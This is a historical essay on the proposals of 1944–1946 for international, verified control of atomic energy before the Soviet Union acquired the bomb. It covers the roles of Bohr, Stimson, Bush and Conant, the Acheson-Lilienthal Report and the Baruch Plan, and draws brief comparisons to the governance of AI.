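# Proposing verified control of a dual-use technology before a rival acquires it

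## What it means to offer controls before a rival has the technology

While a state still leads its rivals in a new technology, it can offer them common rules for using it and a way to check that everyone obeys. The best-known such offer concerned atomic energy. The United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority take charge of the dangerous parts of atomic energy in every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb, turned the proposal down, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, and tested its own bomb three years later.

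Atomic energy is a dual-use technology because its materials, plants and knowledge have both civilian and military uses. The leading state has such a technology or is closest to having it, and the rival is a competitor that does not have it yet. Officials and scientists of the 1940s used "international control" to mean placing atomic energy under binding international rules or an international body. Verification means using monitoring, inspection and other information to judge whether a party is keeping an agreement.

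Artificial intelligence has drawn new attention to the subject. In *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, asks whether "we [are] in September 1945, for AI".

### The leader's assets and the rival's suspicion

The leading state has the most to trade while it alone has the technology. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, written for the State Department, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) listed what the United States then had: bombs, the plants that made their ingredients, raw material, skilled people, practical experience and a broad body of theory. They expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years, as other countries caught up. An asset loses its value in exchange when others will soon have it too, which is a reason to trade it early.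 Stimson (1945) had reasoned in much the same way six months earlier in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, where he asked how long the country could safely enjoy "our momentary superiority".

The rival has reason to be cautious, because an agreement signed while only one side has the weapon may keep things that way. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, holds that Stalin would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Soviet negotiators also argued that talks could not be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce others into agreeing.

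The suspicion had some basis in what the Americans published. Barnard and colleagues assured readers that atomic plants would remain on American soil throughout the transition, so that if the scheme broke down the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". A Soviet reader could take this as a fair description of the danger. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, made the point to President Truman in a July 1946 letter, quoted in Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). He wrote that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue. *Wallace Again*, a newspaper report of September 1946, adds that Wallace thought the Soviets might prefer to stall until they had caught up. A rival can always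 delay, and it loses less by delaying the closer it is to success.

Part of the difficulty is what political scientists call a commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind itself not to exploit power it will gain later. Inspection brings a transparency-security trade-off, because the information that proves a state's compliance may also help an attacker.

The leading state may back its offer with a threat. If it sets a deadline and states a penalty for refusal, the offer becomes an ultimatum. The threat is credible if the rival expects the leading state to carry it out after a refusal but not after compliance. The gravest penalty is preventive war, which a state begins to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. This differs from a preemptive attack, which is meant to forestall an imminent one.

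### Why fission serves both power and bombs

Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Uranium is the only natural substance that can sustain this chain reaction, but most of it is the wrong variety for a bomb. Bomb material can come from an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the scarce variety, uranium-235, or from a reactor, which turns some of the common variety into plutonium, a different element that also splits readily.

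Either product can fuel a power station or fill a bomb. A civilian programme and a military one can therefore use the same mines, refineries, enrichment plants and reactors, and need not differ until someone decides how to use the material. Barnard and colleagues called the two lines of development "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course. Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, had acknowledged this in a joint declaration of 15 November 1945, and gave it as their reason for withholding industrial details until safeguards existed (Truman Library, 1945).

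A plain prohibition is hard to enforce because an inspector who visits a uranium mine can see that people are digging, but not what they or their government intend to do with the ore. Barnard and colleagues concluded that inspection alone would never give security as long as nations ran such operations themselves. They proposed forbidding nations the activity itself, whatever its stated purpose. If only an international body may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation. Their list of dangerous activities included mining and refining uranium, enrichment, running the reactors and separation plants that yield plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. Nations could still use medical and scientific tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which the group believed was unsuitable for bombs unless a state first put it through a difficult separation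 process.

They themselves estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about one kilowatt from a dangerous reactor, where the fuel was made, so around half of all atomic power would have to stay in international hands. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that denaturing is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was.

That error affects the warning time, which is the interval between detecting a violation and the violator having a usable weapon. Any such scheme depends on this interval. Barnard and colleagues thought that a state that seized the fuel of one large power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. They counted removing the denaturant among the obstacles, so their estimate was probably too long.

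### Four kinds of offer

Offers of control differ in what each side has to hand over. Four kinds appeared between 1944 and 1946.

- Sharing information: Truman, Attlee and King offered in November 1945 to exchange basic scientific knowledge, and scientists, with any nation that would fully reciprocate.
- Inspecting national plants: in September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, suggested an international organisation with free access to every country's atomic laboratories, factories and military sites, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.
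- Placing plants under international ownership: in March 1946 Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and run every plant able to make bomb material.
- Banning the weapon: in June 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a convention against possessing, producing or using atomic weapons.

The burdens of such an offer fall unevenly on the two sides. The leading state cannot take back information it discloses, and that information may speed the rival's work. Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson's committee, which forwarded the consultants' report, estimated that the disclosures needed just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped nation as much as a year out of a five-year effort. Inspection is hardest on a closed society, which has more to hide and less experience receiving foreigners. International ownership requires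 the leading state to give up working factories and the rival to give up the right to build its own.

A ban that takes effect before any other measure burdens only the state that has bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Gromyko's terms would have required the United States to destroy its stock within three months. The Soviet Union would have given up only an intention to build bombs, and without inspection no outsider could have told whether it had done so.

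Governments seldom make one of these offers alone. Truman, Attlee and King asked for a United Nations commission that would prepare proposals on scientific exchange, control, eliminating the weapons and inspection. Much of the later argument was therefore about the order in which the parties would disclose information, accept inspection and give up weapons. In Bush's plan of November 1945, which the Department of Energy's *Search for a Policy on International Control* describes, nations would first open their research laboratories, then exchange practical knowledge under inspection, and only at the end commit themselves to purely peaceful use. Gromyko wanted the ban first and enforcement measures afterwards. Each sequence left the other side exposed in the meantime, though both men could claim to be proposing disarmament with safeguards. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a state which gives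 up little in the early stages can also learn a good deal about its rival and then walk away partway through.

### Four possible dates

The bare chronology is short:

- 16 July 1945: the United States tests the first atomic bomb, in the test known as Trinity.
- 6 August 1945: the United States bombs Hiroshima.
- 14 June 1946: Baruch presents the American plan to the United Nations.
- 29 August 1949: the Soviet Union tests its first bomb.

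A leading state can offer controls before the technology works, before anyone has used it, during the monopoly, or just before the rival succeeds. Bush and Conant were writing ten months before Trinity. At that stage there is no monopoly for an agreement to preserve, which should make the rival easier to reassure. But the leading state can trade only a technology that may not work, and by opening talks it tells the rival that the technology is worth pursuing. Such a hint can help the rival considerably. Steury (2005) writes in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that one of the Soviet programme's advantages was the certainty, after 1945, that a bomb could be made to work.

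The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks after the Trinity test. In June, a committee of senior officials had recommended that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it and perhaps suggest later talks. On 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew of the project through espionage, so withholding the details protected less than Truman supposed. A leading state weighing the risks of disclosure needs to know what its rival has already found out, and its estimate may be badly wrong.

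Baruch presented his plan ten months into the American monopoly. By then nobody could doubt that the weapon worked, and the United States had a great deal to offer. It also felt little pressure to compromise. Williams quotes Baruch's view that America could get what it wanted if it insisted, since "we've got it and they haven't".

A leading state that delays its offer until its rival is about to succeed can enjoy its lead for longer, but it may not recognise when that moment has come. On 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test, American intelligence analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 as the earliest. Steury attributes the error largely to the analysts' trust in prewar geological surveys, from which they inferred that the Soviet Union was short of good uranium. They held to this view despite contrary evidence from a source at a chemical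 works in Soviet-occupied Germany, who reported shipments of 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is useful for making uranium metal. The whole United States produced three to five tons a year at the time.

Earlier estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb also gave little guidance, because in 1945 they could have supported either hurrying or waiting. Bush and Conant thought in 1944 that the Soviets could have one in three or four years, while General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, expected it to take twenty. In September 1945 Stimson estimated between four and twenty years, and it took almost exactly four.

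### What the evidence can show

The United States offered control during its monopoly, the Soviet Union declined, and an arms race followed. Zaidi and Dafoe warn against concluding from this that such offers do not work, because the episode is only one observation, and a single large shock to the people deciding could have changed the outcome.

Zaidi and Dafoe also think the failure had more than enough causes. Washington and Moscow were in conflict over Europe and Iran, Stalin was committed to building a bomb, and many American officials gave control only weak support. If several of these causes were each enough to prevent agreement, better timing or terms would not have changed the outcome in 1946, and that outcome is not evidence of how much timing and terms matter where the other obstacles are smaller. Zaidi and Dafoe think only very different circumstances could have produced agreement,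 such as a Soviet leadership content with junior status. Their judgement is informed and plausible, but the refusal alone does not prove it.

The refusal is also weak evidence about the method because nobody ever tried an early, private and sincere offer. Stimson had urged a direct approach to Moscow, but Baruch's offer went through the United Nations. By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. If Stalin had signed, that one success would have proved equally little about the method.

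Zaidi and Dafoe recommend studying how decision makers in the episode took in information, formed beliefs and chose strategies. American government papers record the options that officials considered and the estimates behind their choices, but not how Moscow would have answered a different offer. Soviet records are more direct evidence on that question, but historians have had fewer of them to work with, so Zaidi and Dafoe had to concentrate on the American side.

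Other kinds of evidence extend beyond the 1940s. Game theorists can work out the conditions under which a leading state gains by waiting, bargaining or attacking, but whether Truman and Stalin met those conditions is a question for historians. Comparing many weapons supplies more cases, but they are less alike, since inspecting a germ laboratory is very different from inspecting an enrichment plant. The nuclear programmes of later decades show how governments responded to actual offers, deadlines and air strikes, but most of those governments were far weaker relative to the states pressing them than the Soviet Union was in 1946. Engineers can estimate what an inspector would detect and how soon, but not whether a government would let the inspector in.

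The AI proposals and talks of 2025 and 2026 are evidence of what researchers and governments now want, but it is too early to judge them by their results. The atomic precedent also fits AI poorly in places. Zaidi and Dafoe observe that private companies develop most AI, whereas states controlled and paid for early atomic work. They add that a country can detect another's nuclear tests without its cooperation more easily than it can check another's progress in AI.

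## Papers of 1944 and 1945: when to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb

In the summer of 1944 the Soviet Union was fighting Germany alongside the United States and Britain, but neither ally had told it about the bomb project. According to the Department of Energy, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill had promised in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 that neither country would give a third party information about the bomb without the other's consent, so anyone who wanted to tell the Soviet Union about it had to persuade both leaders.

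### Bohr's proposal and the refusal at Hyde Park

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had fled the occupation in autumn 1943 and joined the British side of the project, was the first to try. He later published long passages of his memorandum to Roosevelt of 3 July 1944 in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). He wanted the side with the lead to open talks with its allies at once, during the war and before the bomb was ready.

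Bohr expected that the lead would not last, because the project had turned out smaller than people had feared and researchers kept finding easier ways to make the material. He thought other countries would follow in secret unless governments exchanged information and opened their industry and military preparations to one another. No government would concede so much without a guarantee that the others were equally bound. Bohr concluded that governments had to discuss their concessions together, and that they could find out whether the others were sincere only through such a discussion.

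In a supplement of March 1945, Bohr separated the first conversation from the final arrangement. At first, the governments need only ask each other what attitude they would take if the developments that physicists already foresaw in outline came about. The final arrangement would open every major technical enterprise, industrial or military, to international control, and a standing committee of experts would adjust the controls as the technology changed. In return, every nation could share in the industrial benefits. Bohr warned that if the leading side waited until its preparations were well advanced, its approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion".

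J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, described how Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union in a 1964 lecture, which Meade (2023) reproduced in *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr did not expect the wartime alliance to survive the peace as things stood. He wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to speak privately to Stalin, or to someone with Stalin's authority. The public would hear of it only once the governments had agreed and the bomb existed. Bohr had some reason to think Moscow would listen. In the spring of 1944, the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa sent him a letter inviting him to Russia, and Bohr concluded from it that the Soviets were interested in atomic energy.

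Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944, and Churchill listened "with obvious irritation", according to *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), an article in a Soviet physics journal. Oppenheimer partly blamed Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, who had not prepared him for the meeting. Bohr met Roosevelt on 26 August. Roosevelt was encouraging and said that he and Churchill would discuss the matter in September. In a follow-up letter on 7 September, Bohr reminded Roosevelt that physicists everywhere had known the principles since before the war, and that when Germany surrendered, its expertise would fall to all the victors.

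Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, on 18 or 19 September and initialled a short aide-mémoire. They rejected the suggestion of informing the world with a view to an international agreement, and resolved to keep the matter in "the utmost secrecy". When a bomb was available they might, after mature consideration, use it against Japan. Britain and the United States would keep working together on military and commercial uses after the war. The official American edition of Churchill's note to Stimson, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, contains the text of the aide-mémoire but omits a third paragraph, which *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) includes. In it, they called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and wanted to be sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

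Bohr wanted a confidential talk with the Soviet government, but Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a different idea, telling the world about the bomb. Bush also misunderstood Bohr's proposal. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records a White House meeting on 22 September at which Cherwell described Bohr's talk with Churchill. Bush came away believing that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and British and American control of the bomb after the war. Bohr's view on postwar control was nearly the opposite. Churchill might have rejected the proposal even if it had been explained more clearly, because, by the Department of Energy's account, he saw an Anglo-American monopoly as the means of securing the peace.

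### A plan that never reached the president

The same White House meeting also alarmed Bush because Roosevelt spoke in favour of complete exchange with Britain after the war. Bush could not object with Cherwell in the room, but three days later he took his worries to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. Bush thought the president meant to keep the bomb between America and Britain and use it to control the peace of the world. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush (1944) wrote that this might drive Russia to "extraordinary efforts" to develop its own bomb in secret, and lead to a clash perhaps twenty years later. Stimson doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to explain this, but he welcomed Bush's offer of a short paper.

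Bush and Conant finished their paper on 30 September 1944. They thought that a free exchange of all scientific information, under the inspecting organisation described earlier, might forestall an arms race that the Soviets could otherwise join within four years. They asked for nearly as much verification as Bohr did, but disagreed with him about when to tell the Soviets. Bush had told Roosevelt on 22 September that he favoured disclosing almost all aspects of the project when the war ended or when the bomb "became used". The Soviets would then have learned about it at the same time as everyone else, rather than in confidence beforehand.

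Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the paper to Roosevelt, so he never accepted or refused it. Roosevelt had also kept the Hyde Park aide-mémoire from his advisers. When he died in April 1945, Truman did not know about it, and Stimson had to ask the British for a photograph of it.

### The last months before the bomb was used

Truman soon received two opinions on the value of the American lead in atomic weapons and how long it would last. Groves (1945), in his *Memorandum to Secretary of War Stimson* of 23 April, wrote that if the United States continued to lead, its future would be much safer and the chances of world peace greater. Two days later Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum discussed with the President*, told Truman that the country almost certainly could not keep its position indefinitely. He expected cheaper methods and more common materials to put the bomb within reach of smaller nations,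 or even groups. He wrote that controlling it would require "thorough-going rights of inspection and internal controls" of a kind nobody had yet contemplated. He did not propose an offer or a date, and wanted a committee to study whether to share the weapon and on what terms.

This led to the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials who met from May. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, wanted to push ahead with research and production and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Following his lead, the committee tentatively decided to stay ahead while seeking political agreements with Moscow. On 6 June, Stimson briefed Truman on a plan under which every country would publish its work on atomic energy and an international committee would have complete power to inspect. The United States would disclose no secrets until control was in place. If the Soviets refused,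 he thought, the United States could build up enough bomb material to avoid being caught helpless.

A group of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory thought that how the United States revealed the bomb would affect its chances of getting any agreement. In *The Franck Report* of 11 June, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating it on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. The United States could then announce that it was ready to give up the weapon if others joined in supervising it. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would make that promise hard to believe, because the country making it would have prepared the weapon in secret and used it without warning. The simplest verification method they suggested was rationing uranium ore.

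The Franck Report also made a second argument, for readers who thought agreement impossible. It said that a race would begin no later than the morning after the first demonstration, and that other nations might then need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. The United States itself needed another five or six years to build a substantial stockpile, so it had good reason to keep its rivals unsure whether the bomb worked. This is a good argument against bombing Japan early, but it counts equally against a demonstration. The proposal for a demonstration therefore depended on the hope that agreement was possible, and in particular on the group's belief that only mistrust, not a lack of desire for agreement, stood in the way.

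James Franck, the chairman, took the report to Washington on 12 June but did not get to see Stimson, according to the Nuclear Museum. Its recommendations did not persuade Stimson or his advisers, including Oppenheimer, Michael Krepon (2011) notes on the blog Arms Control Wonk. Oppenheimer and his fellow scientific advisers did press for something closer to Bohr's idea. At their urging, the Interim Committee advised on 21 June that Truman should tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it. The likely occasion was the coming summit at Potsdam, near Berlin.

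By the time of the summit, Stimson had turned against even that. He was disturbed by what he saw of the Soviet state there, and in a paper he gave Truman on 21 July, he doubted that the United States could safely share the discovery under any system of control until Russia put its proposed constitution into effect. Until then, he wrote, the United States should "go slowly" and look for ways to use its head start to bring about that change. Byrnes opposed approaching the Soviet Union at all. Truman followed the committee's advice only as far as making a casual remark to Stalin on 24 July, without his own interpreter. He did not use the word "atomic" or offer talks, controls or inspection. According to Oppenheimer, those around Truman hoped the remark would at least spare them "the worst reproaches for secrecy and double-dealing".

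### Whether an early approach would have given secrets away for nothing

How much the United States would have disclosed under Bohr's proposal depended on the stage of the talks, which bears on the usual objection that it would have given up its secrets and received nothing in return. Bohr's opening question required no technical details, only a hint that the matter had become urgent, and the basic science was already known in outline. The United States was to share details of its plants as part of an arrangement that opened every country's plants.

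The hint still had some value to a rival. Bohr himself told Roosevelt that any leaked news of American success had probably spurred efforts elsewhere. But the United States would soon reveal this secret anyway. It bombed Hiroshima less than eleven months after the Hyde Park meeting, and that same month it published the Smyth report, an official account of the science behind the bomb. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, writes that officials hoped the report would prevent wild speculation and relieve pressure from scientists to release everything. She judges that it contained too little to help a rival build a weapon. Even so, by the end of August 1945 every government had learned more than Bohr's envoy would have needed to tell Stalin, without promising anything in return.

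Approaching the Soviet Union about the bomb in the autumn of 1944 would have shortened American secrecy by somewhat less than a year, and only if Soviet spies had not already found out about the project. According to the Atomic Archive, Bohr knew that the Russians had been aware of it since 1942.

Bohr's case is weaker on what the approach would have gained. He wrote that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once governments had considered the consequences of refusing. Oppenheimer, who admired him, said in 1964 that he knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope on that score". He added that Bohr was trying to change the situation in which Stalin would decide, so Stalin's conduct in a different situation could not settle the question. That is fair, but it also makes the proposal hard to test. The first talk was easy to accept mainly because it required so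 little. A Soviet government might have welcomed a friendly conversation in 1944 and still refused, two years later, to let foreigners inspect its arms factories.

His warning about delay has more support. In September 1945 Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London with what Stimson described in his diary as "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket". According to the Department of Energy, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes at one tense moment whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The Soviets conceded little, and Byrnes came home disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. The Soviets had other reasons to be stubborn in London, but they plainly treated the American monopoly as pressure to resist.

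### Stimson's reversal and the cabinet of 21 September

While Byrnes was preparing for London, Stimson changed his mind again. In the letter accompanying his memorandum of 11 September 1945, he told Truman that the bomb could not be used directly to force change within Russia. He thought the Soviets would resent a demand for internal reform so much that agreement would become less likely. He still wanted the Soviet state to become freer, but now thought cooperation on the bomb would bring this about sooner.

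He proposed that the United States stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three countries promised never to use one in war without the consent of the other two. They might also share the benefits of commercial and humanitarian uses. He wanted Washington to put this directly to Moscow, after talking to the British, as soon as immediate political considerations allowed. France and China could join later, followed by the United Nations. He thought the Soviets would not take seriously a scheme from a conference of many small nations, and would respond even worse after a series of threats.

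In April Stimson had said that control would require inspection on a scale never before attempted, but his September proposal did not mention inspection or offer any other way for either side to check the bargain. The Americans would have locked away their bombs in return for a Soviet promise to stop a programme that outsiders could not see. Stimson knew he was "gambling on their good faith" and that the Soviets might get into production a little sooner as a result. He thought the greater risk was that no lasting agreement would ever be possible if they built the bomb in an atmosphere of suspicion. He was probably right about how the Soviets would take an American show of strength.

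He presented the plan to the cabinet on 21 September, his last day in office. His colleagues mostly discussed a different question, whether to share information about the bomb. James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, called it "the property of the American people", which the government should not give away without their approval. In polls later that month, about 70 per cent of the public and over 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets with other nations.

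Truman asked those present for their views in writing. Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, supported Stimson in his *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He reasoned that a monopoly that would last twenty years at most was a poor foundation for policy. He also pointed out that Stimson had not recommended revealing how to make the weapon, a point the cabinet had missed. Dean Acheson of the State Department called secrecy futile and dangerous in a memorandum that an online archive posted as *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023). *Pages 61-63 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023), a memorandum by the Secretary of the Interior from the same archive, went furthest. It proposed a general exchange of scientific information with other countries, including the Soviet Union, and renouncing atomic weapons.

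Truman had told Stimson that "we must take Russia into our confidence". But on 3 October he told Congress that he would talk first with Britain and Canada, and five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details with anyone. Byrnes, back from London, told Forrestal and Patterson on 10 October that he would urge the president to delay. The three met again on 23 October, less than three weeks before Attlee's visit. Byrnes reported that Truman had expressed no view on what the talks should cover, according to the *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945).

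### Bush's stages, Washington and Moscow

Byrnes asked Bush for help on 3 November, a week before the British and Canadians arrived. Bush's plan of 5 November moved from open laboratories to practical exchange and then to peaceful use. It included the verification that Stimson had left out, with inspection beginning in the second stage, before any nation had to rely on another's promise to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. As a first step, the United States would invite the Soviet Union to join it and Britain in proposing a United Nations agency to run the programme.

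Byrnes asked what the United States should do with its bombs in the meantime. In a supplementary *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and Groves suggested that the country keep producing the explosive material but, at a suitable point in the talks, announce that it would no longer assemble the material into bombs. It would store the material in bars, for later use in power stations, and invite international inspectors to check them once a workable system existed. Turning the bars into bombs would take time, which would give other countries some warning. Stimson's proposal to halt manufacture would have frozen the American advantage, whereas this plan would let the stock of material keep growing. Until the inspectors came, the Soviets would have to trust that it was stored as bars.

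Truman and Byrnes liked Bush's plan. Entrusting the negotiations to the United Nations would let them put off direct, substantive talks with the Soviets, which particularly appealed to Byrnes. Stimson had warned against this course. Truman, Attlee and King adopted most of the plan in their Washington declaration of 15 November, which Bush largely drafted, but they left the details of inspection to the proposed United Nations commission.

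The Soviets had no part in writing the declaration. Byrnes took it to them in December, at a meeting of the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers in Moscow. He meant only to ask whether they would approve a commission and, Oppenheimer recalled, was rather afraid that they would ask him how to make a bomb. The Soviets showed less interest in the subject than he did. They accepted the commission but had it report on matters affecting security to the Security Council, where each of the great powers had a veto. The General Assembly created the commission on those terms on 24 January 1946, without a dissenting vote.

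The dispute over stages began as soon as the Moscow text was public. The ministers had listed four subjects for the commission's proposals: exchanging basic scientific information, ensuring peaceful use, eliminating atomic weapons, and safeguards, including inspection. Time's *International Safety in a Package* presented them as successive stages, each of which had to succeed before the next could start, and reported that Byrnes had run into "a senatorial hornets' nest". Under that timetable, the United States would have given up its bombs before inspection began. But Truman had promised in a radio address on 9 August 1945 not to reveal the secret of the bomb until there were means to control it, and Bush had put inspection in the second stage. The four items make more sense as subjects the commission had to cover, with safeguards applying throughout.

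That reading removes the worst American fear but leaves open who decides when a stage is complete. If the United States could declare a stage incomplete, it could keep its bombs indefinitely while inspectors toured Soviet plants. If the Soviet Union could block that judgement in the Security Council, or demand the next step before the last one had worked, the Americans might disclose and disarm without ever getting dependable inspection. The ministers in Moscow had agreed to proceed by stages but left this question to the new commission.

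## The 1946 proposals at the United Nations and their inspection terms

The twelve members of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. The commission first met in New York on 14 June 1946, when Baruch presented the American plan. Gromyko presented an incompatible Soviet plan on 19 June. Baruch had taken most of his plan from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and three other consultants wrote in March. The report is named after Dean Acheson, whose committee asked for it, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

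### Why the consultants gave up on inspection alone

The consultants started with the prevailing idea of a treaty banning atomic weapons, enforced by inspectors, but unanimously dropped it after studying the plants. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that one nationally run diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through fine barriers, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, question staff of any rank, and keep track of where scientists, technicians and probably even students worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that able people would want a job looking for evidence of bad faith, and thought it might attract the sort of man who had once joined a Prohibition squad.

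The consultants also worried that inspectors would know too little. An inspector cannot search effectively for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of, and an agency that did no research of its own would soon fall behind the governments it was watching. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used a great deal of power, so a copy would have been hard to hide. But the consultants warned that this was "not a law of nature". If somebody found a method that needed only a smaller plant, the inspectors had to know about it first.

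The Acheson-Lilienthal Report identified national rivalry as the central problem. If a country ran legal reactors, its rival would suspect it of diverting the plutonium, and that suspicion would give the rival a reason to begin secret work.

Under the consultants' plan, the Atomic Development Authority would hold every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the dangerous plants. Any national mine or reactor would then be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to determine its purpose. Seizing or obstructing one of the Authority's plants would be an equally clear signal. The consultants admitted that a careful government might hide a single mine or factory, but they thought nobody could conceal the whole effort because getting from ore to a bomb required so many large and unusual undertakings.

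The Authority would have done most of its inspecting in the course of other work. Its geologists would learn about a country's ore by surveying it, and its engineers would see inside national power stations while advising the people who ran them. The Authority could leave a deposit unmined if the output would be hard to audit, or choose an enrichment method because it was easy to check. Only raw materials would need systematic, large-scale inspection. If the Authority suspected a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in. The consultants offered this procedure as an idea to explore, and did not say what would happen if the government refused.

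The design depended on uranium being scarce. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the reaction. The consultants believed that rich deposits of either metal occurred only in unusual geological conditions, so the Authority would have limited areas to watch. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s uranium had proved too common for control of the mines to work. The consultants had asked only for arrangements that would hold for the next decade or two, but their main safeguard might have failed sooner.

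### Spreading the plants and denaturing the fuel

The Authority's plants would have to be on some country's territory. In 1946 the main atomic plants were all in the United States: Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Barnard and colleagues accepted that this left other countries with no protection except American good intentions or a secret programme of their own. They wanted the charter to distribute plants and stockpiles to keep a balance among nations. A United Nations guard at each site could be little more than a token against the host country's army. Other countries' real protection would be having similar plants and materials on their own soil.

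If the Soviet Union had seized the Authority's reactors on its territory, other governments would have known at once, and Soviet engineers would still have needed time to produce a bomb. The United States could have used that time to take over the plants on its own territory and use them to make bombs. Spreading the plants among countries ensured that the other side could respond during the warning time, but did not lengthen it.

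The arrangement had an obvious drawback, since a country with no atomic industry would receive a factory for bomb material that it might one day seize. Baruch told the Commission that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, whereas one that seized a plant might need twelve months, or much less if it had prepared in secret. He added that presumably no nation would start a war with only one bomb. Dispersing the plants would have brought the Soviet Union close to equality but given the United States less warning of an attack.

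The consultants hoped to recover some of that time by denaturing the fuel. The Authority would mix uranium-235 or plutonium with another isotope of the same element, which has a different atomic weight but behaves the same way in chemical reactions. Ordinary chemical processes could not separate the two, so a government that wanted the explosive part back would need a smaller version of the Oak Ridge separation plant. Because the mixture would still work in a reactor, the Authority could lease it to nations for their own power stations.

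Some of the public took denaturing for a guarantee. To correct this impression, Groves called together twelve of the project's scientists, including Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, who had both helped write the March report. In a Department of State press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), they estimated that building a separation plant and processing enough fuel for a significant number of bombs would take between one and three years. A government that already had such a plant would need only months. Unless there was reasonable assurance that no such plant existed, they thought it unwise to count on even a year. The consultants had wanted denaturing to reduce the burden of inspection, but it would work only if inspectors could find hidden plants.

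The scientists also conceded that some denatured material could still make a weapon, though a much less effective one. For plutonium this was the main defect, because adding the isotope plutonium-240 makes a bomb harder to design and its power less certain but does not stop it from exploding. Denaturing works better for uranium, because uranium-235 diluted with enough uranium-238 must be enriched again before it can be used in a weapon. Without safe plutonium fuel, fewer power reactors could have stayed in national hands, and the Authority would have had to run more of the world's atomic power than the consultants had planned. By June Baruch was telling the Commission that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure.

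### What Baruch changed

Baruch kept the Authority, the line between dangerous and safe activities, and the dispersal of plants. His early survey of uranium and thorium also had a precedent, since Barnard and colleagues had already called control of raw materials the Authority's first job. Baruch added another reason for the survey, which was that nobody could plan production fairly until everyone knew where the world's ore was.

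Baruch loosened the rule on ownership. The consultants wanted the Authority to do all the mining itself, but Baruch proposed "managerial control or ownership" and would have let the form of control vary with the type of deposit. He wanted to interfere as little as possible with existing private, corporate and state arrangements.

His largest addition was punishment. He listed five offences for which the treaty should fix penalties:

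- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that belonged to the Authority or operated under its licence;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

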